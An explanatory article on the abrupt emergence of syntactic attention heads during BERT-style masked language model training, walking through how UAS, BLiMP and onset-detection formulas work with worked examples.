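# The sudden appearance of syntactic attention heads in masked language model training

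## Masked language models, attention heads and dependency grammar

A masked language model (MLM) is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Its training data is plain text with no grammatical labels. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is the best-known example. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports that during a short window early in the training of BERT-style models, some components called attention heads begin to link words to their grammatical partners, such as a verb to its object. The prediction error drops steeply over the same period, and soon afterwards the models start to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

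Researchers had known since 2019 that finished BERT models contain heads of this kind, but they did not know whether the models use this syntactic structure. The heads could be a by-product of training that hardly affects the predictions, and this is hard to rule out by studying only a finished model. Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by watching the structure form during training and by training models in which it cannot form.

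### Predicting hidden words

If the sixth word of "The dog near the cats chews old bones" is hidden, a masked language model receives "The dog near the cats ____ old bones" and must assign every entry in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model built around this old exercise, which psychologists call the cloze task. The usual alternative, used by GPT models, is to predict each word only from the words before it. A left-to-right model would therefore have to predict the verb from "The dog near the cats" alone. A model that reads in both directions can also use "old bones", but the verb must be hidden. Otherwise, information about it would leak back to its own position through the layers of the network, and the task would become trivial.

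BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, called tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones break into pieces ("souvenir" becomes three). In each stretch of text, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. It replaces 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Some of the chosen tokens are left unmasked because the marker never occurs in the text that people later feed to the model, and a network that did useful work only at marked positions would perform badly on that text. Because any visible token might be a random replacement, the network also has to keep a usable representation of every token.

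The training loss measures how badly the predictions went. For each hidden token, take the probability $p$ that the model gave to the true answer; the surprise is $-\log p$, and the loss is the average surprise over all the hidden tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log P(x_i \mid \text{text with } M \text{ hidden})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "chews" a probability of 0.5 incurs a surprise of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6. A model with no idea at all, spreading its bets evenly over 30,000 tokens, would score about 10.3. Reading the scale backwards is often more helpful: a loss of 2 means that the true token typically received a probability of about 0.14. (BERT's original training had a second task as well, judging whether one passage followed another in the source. The loss that matters here is the loss on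 hidden words.)

At each training step, the program feeds in a batch of text, computes the loss, and slightly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that would have lowered it. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, which comes to nearly 20,000 hidden tokens per step. They ran a million steps, or roughly 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Checkpoints allow researchers to study training afterward, but they can time a change only to the interval between two checkpoints.

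Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different models because the weights start at random values. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, and repeating a run with several seeds shows whether a result depends on chance. Chen and colleagues trained each of their main model types from three seeds. They used books and Wikipedia, as in the original, but with a more recent copy of Wikipedia and sequences of 512 tokens throughout. They planned for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, when training was numerically stable for every seed. For comparison, they also used MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 BERT-base runs from different seeds, five of which have intermediate checkpoints.

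### Attention heads

The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. At first this vector reflects little more than the token's identity and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer attention heads move information between the vectors of different tokens.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, set out the arithmetic. For each token $i$ a head computes three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

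$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much token $i$ attends to token $j$, and $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The table gives invented weights for three heads processing the word "bones". Each row sums to one.

| | The | dog | near | the | cats | chews | old | bones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
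| Head A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Head C | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Head A fetches information almost entirely from the verb, and Head B from the adjective. Head C produces close to a plain average of the sentence. We can't tell what Head B does from one word in one sentence. It might pick out adjectives, or it might look one word to the left, and we would need many sentences to tell which.

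BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models and the size that Chen and colleagues trained, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Nobody assigns functions to the heads. The transformations that produce their queries, keys and values start out random, like the rest of the network, and training adjusts them only to lower the loss.

When the program hides "bones", the vector at that position initially contains only a mask marker and a position, so a head can find the right verb there only by using what earlier layers have gathered from the surrounding words. An attention weight determines how much of one value vector enters a head's output, but not how much the final prediction changes, since later layers may use that output heavily or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this doubt about attention, which is one reason that finding a head like Head A does not show that the model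 depends on it.

### Dependency trees

Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of links between pairs of words. Every word except the root, which is usually the main verb, depends on exactly one other word, called its parent. A parent may have any number of dependents. Linguists often call the parent the "head" of its dependent, but this report uses "parent" to avoid confusion with attention heads, which are unrelated.

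The root of the example sentence is "chews". "Dog" depends on "chews" as its subject (labeled *nsubj*), and "bones" depends on it as its direct object (*dobj*). "Old" depends on "bones" as an adjectival modifier (*amod*), and the first "The" depends on "dog" as its determiner (*det*). "Near" also depends on "dog", "cats" depends on "near", and the second "the" depends on "cats". These links form a tree with "chews" at the top and "dog" directly connected to it, although three words separate the two in the sentence.

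The analysis just given is partly a matter of convention. It follows Stanford Dependencies, the scheme that both Clark and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use to score attention. Universal Dependencies, another widely used scheme, would attach "cats" directly to "dog" and make "near" a dependent of "cats". A network trained without either scheme may follow different conventions, so its links can be sensible and still count as errors.

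A word's neighbours in the tree tend to be good evidence about the word. If "chews" is hidden again, the nearest word to the left is "cats", a plural, and a model that relied on it might predict "chew" or "sleep". The subject, "dog", requires a singular verb. The object, "bones", requires a verb that takes an object and suggests one of the few things that dogs do to bones. If "bones" is hidden instead, "chews" suggests something an animal might put in its mouth, and "old" makes a noun likely. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which the hidden word is "nests" and the useful words are its parent "builds" and its modifier "ugly". A head that reliably brings information about a word's grammatical partners to its position would therefore help to lower the loss, which is a reason for training to produce one.

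The same sentence also shows why this is only an argument for usefulness. A model that ignored word order and used only the presence of "dog", "old" and "bones" nearby would still rank "chews" highly. Many grammatically related words are also adjacent, as "old" and "bones" are, so a crude rule of looking one word over often finds the right one. Good predictions of hidden words can come from grammar, topic or proximity, and the loss alone does not distinguish among them.

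Chen and colleagues use the term syntactic attention structure (SAS) for a model's tendency to form heads that specialise in particular dependency relations, as Heads A and B seem to. They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words for which the attention weights give the correct parent. UAS measures only the inside of the model, so learning whether the structure matters also requires a measure of how the model behaves.

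### Measuring behaviour: BLiMP and GLUE

The measure of grammar is BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), an English test made up of pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and the other not. For example, "These patients do respect themselves" is acceptable and "These patients do respect himself" is not. The test has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, in 12 groups that range from subject-verb agreement to the placement of words like "ever". A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair are equal in length, so a preference for short sentences or common words should not decide the outcome. A model gets a pair right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher.

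Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Warstadt and colleagues report that a model based only on the frequencies of sequences of up to five words gets 61.2% right. Individual human judges agree with the labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 judges matches them on 96.4% of pairs.

Scoring a whole sentence is straightforward for a left-to-right model. It multiplies the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end, and the product is the probability of the sentence. A masked model offers no such chain, because each of its predictions already takes in the words on both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. Hide the first token, record the log probability that the model gives to the true one, put it back, hide the second, and continue to the end of the sentence.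 The score is the sum:

$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid W \text{ with } w_t \text{ hidden})$$

For the patients example, this takes five predictions per sentence. The unacceptable version may lose points both at "himself", which fits badly after a plural subject, and at "patients", because "himself" is visible later in the sentence. To illustrate the rule, Chen and colleagues suppose average scores per word of −0.8 for the good sentence and −6.0 for the bad one. The model would get this item right, as it would if the good sentence scored −5.9, because accuracy ignores the margin.

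The score overestimates the probability of words that span several tokens, as Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. When only one piece of "souvenir" is hidden, the model can easily predict it from the other two, so the word looks far more probable than it should. Kauf and Ivanova correct this by also hiding any pieces of the word that follow the one being scored. On BLiMP, the correction raises the scores of four fully trained models by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues used the original version, so small differences between their figures and other people's mean little. Comparisons between checkpoints of one model are probably safer, because the checkpoints all split words in the same way.

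A more basic complaint, made in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), is that the templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge the implausibility, giving "Sam ran around some glaciers" as an example, but reply that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in score still reflects the grammatical contrast. That seems right for any single pair, but it does not address the lack of variety, which makes a high BLiMP average weaker evidence about the long, untidy sentences of ordinary prose. The average also covers more than syntax, since some sets test word forms ("broke" versus "broken") or the meaning of quantifiers.

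GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the other test that recurs in this research, is a collection of nine English tasks, including judging the sentiment of a film review, recognising a paraphrase and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Unlike BLiMP, it involves training the model further on labelled examples of each task before scoring. Researchers usually report the average score over the tasks.

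## How syntactic attention is measured

Researchers measure syntactic attention by using the attention weights to guess each word's grammatical parent, then comparing the guesses with an existing grammatical analysis. Clark and colleagues developed a simple version of this method for a finished BERT model in 2019, and Chen and colleagues apply a slightly different version to successive training checkpoints. The method picks out the largest weights the model already produces, so it requires no further training.

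### From attention weights to a score

A grammatical analysis links whole words, but BERT attends from token to token, so Clark and colleagues convert its attention weights into weights between words. When a word is split into several tokens, as about 8% of the words in their data are, they sum the weights to its tokens and average the weights from them. For example, if the weights from "bought" to the three tokens of "souvenir" are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then "bought" attends to "souvenir" with a weight of 0.4. If the weights from those tokens to "bought" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, then "souvenir" attends to "bought" with their mean, also 0.4. The attention from each word still adds up to one.

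Each head then makes one guess for each word. Write $\alpha^h_{ij}$ for the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ in head $h$. In Chen and colleagues' version, the guess for word $i$ is the other word with the largest weight in either direction:

$$f_h(i) = \arg\max_{j \neq i}\; \max\left(\alpha^h_{ij},\, \alpha^h_{ji}\right)$$

The inner maximum is there because a head can link a verb and its object through attention from the verb to the object or from the object to the verb. Clark and colleagues instead scored the two directions separately and kept the better one. For all but one of the relations they list, the better direction was from the dependent to the parent. They suggest this is because a word has only one parent but may have several dependents.

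The next step picks the best head for each relation. Let $R$ be the set of all pairs $(i, j)$ in the annotated text in which word $i$ depends on word $j$ through one particular relation, such as direct object. The head chosen for that relation is the one with the most correct guesses:

$$\hat h_R = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(i,j) \in R} \mathbf{1}[f_h(i) = j]$$

The UAS pools the results of these chosen heads over all the relations:

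$$\text{UAS} = \frac{\sum_R \sum_{(i,j) \in R} \mathbf{1}[f_{\hat h_R}(i) = j]}{\sum_R |R|}$$

A relation's label determines which attention head is used for a word, but the prediction counts as correct if it identifies the word's parent. Chen and colleagues compute the score on 1,000 randomly chosen documents from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English.

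The sentence "Dogs chew old bones" is short enough to score by hand. "Dogs" depends on "chew" as its subject, "bones" on "chew" as its object, and "old" on "bones" as its adjective. "Chew" is the root, so only the other three words are scored. The weights below are invented, and each row gives the attention from one word.

| | Head P: Dogs | chew | old | bones | Head Q: Dogs | chew | old | bones |
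|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| chew | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| old | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| bones | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In Head P, the largest weight between "Dogs" and any other word is the 0.70 that "Dogs" gives to "chew", so the guess is "chew", which is correct. The guess is also "chew" for "bones" (0.75), which is correct, and for "old" (0.45), which is wrong because the parent of "old" is "bones". Head Q mostly attends to the next word. Its guesses are correct for "Dogs" (0.80) and for "old", which gives 0.80 to "bones" and receives 0.70 from "chew". For "bones", the largest weight is the 0.80 it receives from "old", so the guess is "old", which is wrong.

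Each head is correct on two of the three words, but the pooled score is 100% because Head P is correct on the object, Head Q on the adjective, and both on the subject. Head Q contributes to this score despite having no visible sensitivity to grammar.

### Comparison with a fixed offset

Related words are so often adjacent that many parents can be guessed from position alone. In Clark and colleagues' data, the rule "the parent is always the next word" is right 26.3% of the time, and a rule with a separate fixed distance for each relation is much more accurate for many relations. Beating a random choice among the words of the sentence is therefore weak evidence that a head tracks syntax. The trained BERT model also has heads suited to guessing by position, with four putting more than half of their attention on the previous word and five on the next word.

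Clark and colleagues report the best head for each relation alongside the best fixed offset. An offset of +1 means that the parent is one word to the right of the dependent, and −2 means that it is two words to the left. In "chews old bones", for example, "chews" is the parent of "bones", so the offset is −2.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object (*dobj*) | 86.8 | 40.0 | −2 |
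| Determiner (*det*) | 94.3 | 51.7 | +1 |
| Object of a preposition (*pobj*) | 76.3 | 34.6 | −2 |
| Clause used as a complement (*ccomp*) | 48.8 | 12.4 | −2 |
| Subject (*nsubj*) | 58.5 | 45.5 | +1 |
| Adjectival modifier (*amod*) | 75.6 | 68.3 | +1 |
| Verb particle, as in "give up" (*prt*) | 99.1 | 91.4 | −1 |
| Preposition (*prep*) | 66.7 | 61.8 | −1 |
| Noun modifying a noun (*nn*) | 70.4 | 70.2 | +1 |
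| All relations, one head | 34.5 | 26.3 | +1 |

Particles have the highest accuracy in the table, 99.1%, but this is among the less informative results because a particle's verb is usually the word before it. The 48.8% for complement clauses is far more impressive because it is nearly four times the baseline. Direct objects, determiners and objects of prepositions give the clearest evidence of heads that follow grammar, with gains of more than 40 points over the baseline. For one noun modifying another, as in "stock market", the best head does almost no better than the baseline.

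That last head, the tenth in layer 4, apparently relies on position for some relations and does something more selective for others. It is also the best head for adjectives and auxiliary verbs, whose parents tend to be the next word. But it finds the parent of 82.5% of passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was quickly eaten", while the best offset finds only 40.5%.

For possessives, one head attends to the *'s*, whereas Stanford Dependencies treats the possessing noun as the dependent. Clark and colleagues count attention to the *'s* as correct because they consider the behaviour syntactic even where it departs from the convention. They also warn that their table favours relations on which attention does well, and that on many others the best head barely improves on the offset baseline.

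### Specialised heads but no complete tree

The last row of the table shows that no single head comes close to parsing a sentence. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, reached a similar result with two larger models, BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more data. They used a different collection of parsed English, annotated with Universal Dependencies, and counted a link as correct whichever of the two words was the parent. BERT-large's best heads recovered 86.4% of direct objects and 60.7% of subjects, while the most common offset recovered about 40% of each. For adjectives the gap was smaller, with 84.0% for the best head and 78.7% for the offset. The best heads of a BERT-large with random weights scored 12.9% on objects and 16.8% on subjects, so the links come from training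 rather than from the architecture.

Htut and colleagues then asked whether any head contains a whole tree. For each head, they computed the maximum spanning tree, the tree that connects all the words in a sentence through the links with the greatest total attention weight, and gave the algorithm the correct root. Even with this help, the best trees were only slightly more accurate than a baseline that always branches to the right.

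A relation can also be too broad for one head to cover. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) describes a head in layer 3 that finds the noun for an adjective when the two are at most two positions apart, and another in layer 7 that finds it when they are further apart, as "stable" and "economy" are in "a stable, green economy". A score that allows only one head per relation leaves out one of these two, so it may understate how much syntax the attention weights contain.

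Clark and colleagues estimated that larger amount by training a small parser on the attention weights of all 144 heads while leaving BERT unchanged. A weighted combination of the heads found the correct parent for 61% of words. The figure rose to 77% when the weighting could depend on the two words, represented by standard word vectors from outside BERT. The same parser reached 30% on a BERT whose layers had random weights. A small network given the word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, reached 58%. The gap between 58% and 77% is therefore the best measure of what BERT's attention contributes.

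Clark and colleagues think that the attention weights hold a fairly thorough representation of English syntax, while Htut and colleagues doubt that analysing the weights directly reveals much of what BERT has learned. Both can be right, since a trained parser can combine many weak cues that no single head displays. But such a parser has learned from annotated sentences, so some of its accuracy may not come from BERT. The simple UAS largely avoids this problem, although it misses whatever the heads represent jointly.

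### Choosing heads with labelled data

The simple score does use labels, but only to choose heads. Chen and colleagues' formulas use the same sentences to choose the best head for a relation and to score that head. Neither they nor Clark and colleagues describe a separate set of sentences for choosing. Choosing and scoring on the same sentences favours heads that do well on them by chance.

The effect is larger for rarer relations. If 144 independent heads were each right half the time in the long run, the highest-scoring head would score about 68% on 50 examples of a relation, but only about 52% on 5,000. Common relations make up most of the pooled UAS, so its inflation is probably small. The inflation is also present at every checkpoint, so it could hardly produce a sudden rise.

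A more serious worry is that a head can raise the score just by attending to a fixed position. Because the pooled UAS may use a different head for each relation, a fair baseline should also use a different offset for each relation, and such a baseline would score well above 26.3%. Chen and colleagues follow a single UAS curve over training without subtracting what the best offsets would achieve, so some of a rise in that curve could come from heads that have only learned to attend to a neighbour. Their two-way rule reduces this risk somewhat, because if a head always puts the same large weight on the next word, a word's left and right neighbours tie for the largest weight and the guess is no longer reliable. Head Q avoided this tie in the example only because its weights were uneven.

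### Whether attention shows what a model uses

UAS records which word has the largest weight and ignores how large that weight is. This matters because much of BERT's attention goes to no word at all. BERT adds a separator marker at the end of each passage, and in layers 6 to 10 more than half of the attention goes to these markers. Clark and colleagues leave the markers out when they look for the largest weight. A head that gave the separator 0.90 and the correct parent 0.04 would count as correct as long as every other word received less. (Chen and colleagues also track the size of the weight on the correct word, as a continuous alternative to UAS.)

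Attention to the separator also shows that a large weight can have little effect. In the head that links objects to verbs, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues tested whether this attention does anything by calculating how sensitive BERT's training loss is to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, small changes to the weights on the separator hardly affect the loss. They infer that a head attends to the separator as a way of doing nothing when its function does not apply.

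This is part of a wider dispute over whether attention weights explain what a model does. According to Clark and colleagues, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in 2019 that attention often fails as an explanation because the weights frequently disagree with other measures of a word's importance, and one can often change them substantially without altering the prediction. Chen and colleagues take up a related objection, that attention weights are an unreliable guide to how information flows. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "chews" already contains information from other words, so a head that attends to that position may be collecting information about something other than the verb.

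Clark and colleagues reply that they want to know what information a model has learned, and that a head that tracks direct objects is a finding even if the model does not always use it. This is a reasonable defence of their own study, but it is less helpful to Chen and colleagues, who want to know whether grammatical ability depends on these heads. Chen and colleagues treat UAS only as a sign that the structure is present, and leave it to other experiments to test whether the model uses it.

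### Two scores with the same name

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, study how the emergence of syntactic heads depends on the amount of training data, and they too report a UAS. Theirs is stricter. They choose one head and one direction of attention, and that choice has to serve for every relation:

$$\text{UAS}_{\text{one head}} = \max_{h,\,d}\; \frac{\sum_R \sum_{(i,j) \in R} \mathbf{1}[f_{h,d}(i) = j]}{\sum_R |R|}$$

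Here $d$ is the direction and $f_{h,d}(i)$ is the word with the largest weight in that direction. With the same weights and the same rule about direction, this score cannot exceed the pooled one. In the example above, Heads P and Q reach 67% by the strict method and 100% by the pooled one. Catteau and colleagues report separate scores for individual relations and allow a different head for each. Their model is also smaller, with 4 layers of 8 heads. A UAS of 0.3 in their paper is therefore not equivalent to 0.3 under Chen and colleagues' formula.

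It is unclear which version Chen and colleagues plotted. Catteau and colleagues say that they follow the code from the earlier study, but the two papers print different formulas. In Chen and colleagues' plots, the finished MultiBERTs score roughly 0.4, which is close to the 34.5% that Clark and colleagues found for one head on all relations and below the accuracy of every specialised head in the table above. The curves may therefore show something closer to the single-head score, although poor results on relations outside the table, or errors caused by the two-way rule, could also lower a pooled score that far. If the curves do show something closer to a single-head score, this would change the meaning of their height more than the timing of their rise.

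## The sudden drop in loss and the order in which abilities appear

By 2021, researchers knew that masked language models learn most of their grammar early in training. They did not know whether this happens gradually or suddenly, or what changes inside the model when it happens.

### Earlier studies of grammar over training

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers all share the same weights, for a million steps. They tested its checkpoints with linear classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the model's vector for that word. Accuracy on parts of speech and types of phrase rose quickly over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. In a parallel study, *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa for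 a million steps and found that 97% of the improvement on such classifiers came in the first 20% of training. On most of the BLiMP grammar tests they examined, RoBERTa learned at least as fast. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, gives the same 20% figure for masked models in general, based partly on this result.

Models that predict the next word also learn grammar in a fairly regular order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that models with different architectures improve on BLiMP along very similar paths. At first they behave like a model that only uses which words have occurred recently, later more like one based on short word sequences, and with time they seem to depend more on sentence structure.

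These studies did not show which part of the network had changed, because a classifier can extract information that the model never uses and a BLiMP score measures only behaviour. Chiang and colleagues published pictures of attention at different stages but did not score the attention against a grammatical analysis. Liu and colleagues saved many checkpoints up to step 12,800 but only one every 20,000 steps after that, so a change that took a few thousand steps could easily fall between two checkpoints.

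### The baseline runs

Chen and colleagues released their study in September 2023 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in May 2024. Their baseline is an ordinary BERT-base with nothing added to the loss. Each batch contains 256 sequences of 512 tokens. The learning rate, which scales the adjustments to the weights, rises to 0.0001 over the first 10,000 steps and then declines linearly.

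Numerical instability limits the analysis to 300,000 steps. Researchers can restart an unstable run, but the restart may itself cause an abrupt change that would be hard to tell apart from the kind they are looking for.

The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, which must be a mistake. Each batch holds 256 × 512 = 131,072 tokens, so 100,000 steps use about 13 billion. The figure of 39 million tokens for 300,000 steps is also too low by a factor of a thousand. The error doesn't affect the curves, which use steps, but it does affect estimates of how much text a model needs before the structure appears.

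### The sequence of changes

Early in training, the attention weights predict grammatical parents poorly, and the model does little better than chance on BLiMP. UAS then rises abruptly. Chen and colleagues call the start of this rise the structure onset. The loss on hidden words begins to fall steeply at about the same time.

UAS levels off almost at once, while the loss keeps falling. During this second part of the fall, BLiMP accuracy starts to rise sharply, which Chen and colleagues call the capabilities onset. The loss then levels off too. All three seeds follow this order, although they differ in how steady UAS remains after its jump.

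The exact timing is less clear. Chen and colleagues describe the drop in loss as "consistently spanning 20K-30K timesteps", which could mean that it runs from step 20,000 to step 30,000 or that it lasts for 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The first reading fits their other evidence better:

- They place the change well after step 10,000, and they mark the structure onset on a plot that covers only about the first 25,000 steps.
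- They measure the size of the jump in UAS over the 5,000 steps that follow the onset, which would be an odd choice if the jump took much longer.
- They describe the MultiBERTs, whose UAS has levelled off by step 20,000, as only slightly faster than their own runs. A drop that began near step 20,000 and lasted for 30,000 steps would not end until step 50,000.

The structure onset is therefore probably near step 20,000, and the capabilities onset thousands of steps later. At 131,072 tokens per step, the model has processed roughly 2.6 billion tokens by step 20,000, counting repeats.

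Scores on BLiMP and GLUE barely change after this period. Average BLiMP accuracy is 74% at step 100,000 and 75% at step 300,000, and the average GLUE score is 0.74 at both. The model still improves at its training task between these steps. Its loss falls from 1.77 to 1.55, so the typical probability it gives the right token rises from about 0.17 to 0.21.

GLUE improves earlier than BLiMP. Its average jumps at the structure onset, along with UAS, as do the scores on most of its individual tasks. GLUE possibly improves earlier because the model is trained further before it is scored, here for three passes through the labelled examples. A checkpoint can do well if its vectors contain information that this training can use, whereas BLiMP depends on the probabilities that the model already assigns.

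The BLiMP average also hides differences between groups of tests. Most groups improve clearly at the capabilities onset, but accuracy on some falls at the structure onset. Chen and colleagues note this without explaining it. Perhaps a newly learned syntactic rule can lower accuracy while it is still crude. For example, a model that has just begun to match verbs with nouns might choose the nearest noun, and so do worse than before on sentences where a noun of the wrong number stands between the subject and the verb. Nobody has tested this explanation on these checkpoints, but the dips show that better syntactic attention does not immediately mean better grammar.

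### Locating an onset

To avoid choosing the onsets by eye, Chen and colleagues define the break in a curve as the point where its slope increases most. For a quantity $f$ measured over training and a fixed distance $\Delta$, such as 5,000 steps, the break is

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \Big( [f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)] \Big)$$

The first bracket is the change over the next $\Delta$ steps, and the second is the change over the previous $\Delta$ steps. If one of the three points has no checkpoint, the value there is estimated from the available checkpoints.

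The numbers below are invented. The rows marked "slope change" give the value of the expression at each step with $\Delta$ = 5,000.

| Step (thousands) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAS | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Slope change | | 0.00 | 0.01 | **0.17** | −0.16 | −0.03 | 0.01 | |
| BLiMP accuracy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
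| Slope change | | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | **0.09** | −0.07 | −0.03 | |
| Loss | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Slope change | | 0.1 | 0.0 | −1.7 | 0.6 | **0.8** | 0.3 | |

UAS rises by 0.02 just before step 20,000 and by 0.19 just after it. The difference, 0.17, is the largest in its row, so the structure onset is at step 20,000. By the same calculation, the capabilities onset is at step 25,000.

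The formula gives the wrong step for the loss. Its value is largest at step 30,000, where the fall is slowing down, but the steep part begins at step 20,000. The slope becomes more negative at the start of a drop, so finding that point requires applying the formula to $-f$ or taking the minimum instead of the maximum. Chen and colleagues give only the version for a rising curve, although they also refer to breaks in the loss.

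Almost any curve, even a very gradual one, has a point where the slope changes most, and the formula will return that point. Finding a break this way is therefore not evidence that a change was sudden. The evidence for suddenness is the size of the change relative to the rest of the curve. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely the onsets can be located, and Chen and colleagues mention that they saved checkpoints less often by the time of the structure onset than at the beginning of training.

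### A temporary rise in complexity

Chen and colleagues also looked for a change in the complexity of the model's internal representations, which they measured mainly by intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. A BERT-base vector has 768 numbers, but if all the vectors lay along a single curve, their intrinsic dimension would be 1.

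They estimate it with a method called TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second-nearest, $r_2$. If the vectors are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, at least locally, then the ratio of the two distances follows a simple law:

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d} \qquad (x \geq 1)$$

The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only about 1.07 in ten, because a space with more dimensions has much more room just beyond the nearest neighbour. The method finds the $d$ that best matches the observed ratios.

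The intrinsic dimension declines for most of training but rises between the two onsets. The decline resumes at about the time that BLiMP accuracy starts to rise sharply. Chen and colleagues relate this pattern to the information bottleneck theory, in which a network first memorises details of its data and then compresses them, keeping what is useful for the task. They interpret the rise as a memorisation phase and the later decline as compression.

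The data are consistent with this account, but also with others. A higher dimension means that the vectors vary in more independent ways, which could happen because the model has begun to represent new distinctions, including grammatical ones, without memorising anything. The vectors also come from a special marker at the start of every input, whereas the model predicts hidden words from the vectors at those words' positions, where complexity could develop differently.

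Two other measures give a mixed picture. One is an approximation to the Fisher information, which Chen and colleagues compute as the squared length of the gradient of the loss:

$$\left\lVert \nabla L_{\text{MLM}} \right\rVert_2^2$$

The gradient-based measure of complexity rises sharply as the syntactic heads form, stops rising abruptly at the capabilities onset, and then declines slowly. This curve resembles the one for intrinsic dimension, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. A large gradient means that small changes to the weights can alter the loss a great deal, so it is unsurprising while the loss is dropping fast. The overall size of the weights, the other measure, grows throughout training and somewhat faster from the capabilities onset. It shows no temporary peak, so whether the model becomes simpler after the onset depends on how one defines complexity.

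### Is the change really sudden?

The choice of metric can create a jump in a plot. According to Chen and colleagues, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found in 2023 that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from scores with a threshold, such as accuracy, and that these abilities often improve smoothly when measured on a continuous scale.

UAS and BLiMP accuracy both use a threshold to mark each item right or wrong. Suppose a model's log score for a grammatical sentence minus its log score for the ungrammatical partner rises by 0.5 every few thousand steps, from −1.2 to −0.7, −0.2 and 0.3. The pair counts as wrong at the first three measurements and right at the fourth. If many pairs crossed zero at about the same time, average accuracy would jump even though the model had improved at a constant rate.

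Chen and colleagues therefore replaced both scores. Instead of counting how often the correct word receives the largest attention weight, they averaged the weight on the correct word. For BLiMP they used the relative likelihood of the two sentences:

$$\frac{p}{p + \bar p}$$

where $p$ belongs to the grammatical sentence and $\bar p$ to the ungrammatical one. In the example just given, this quantity would go from 0.23 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.57, which is a steady rise. In the real runs, the jumps remained on both continuous scales.

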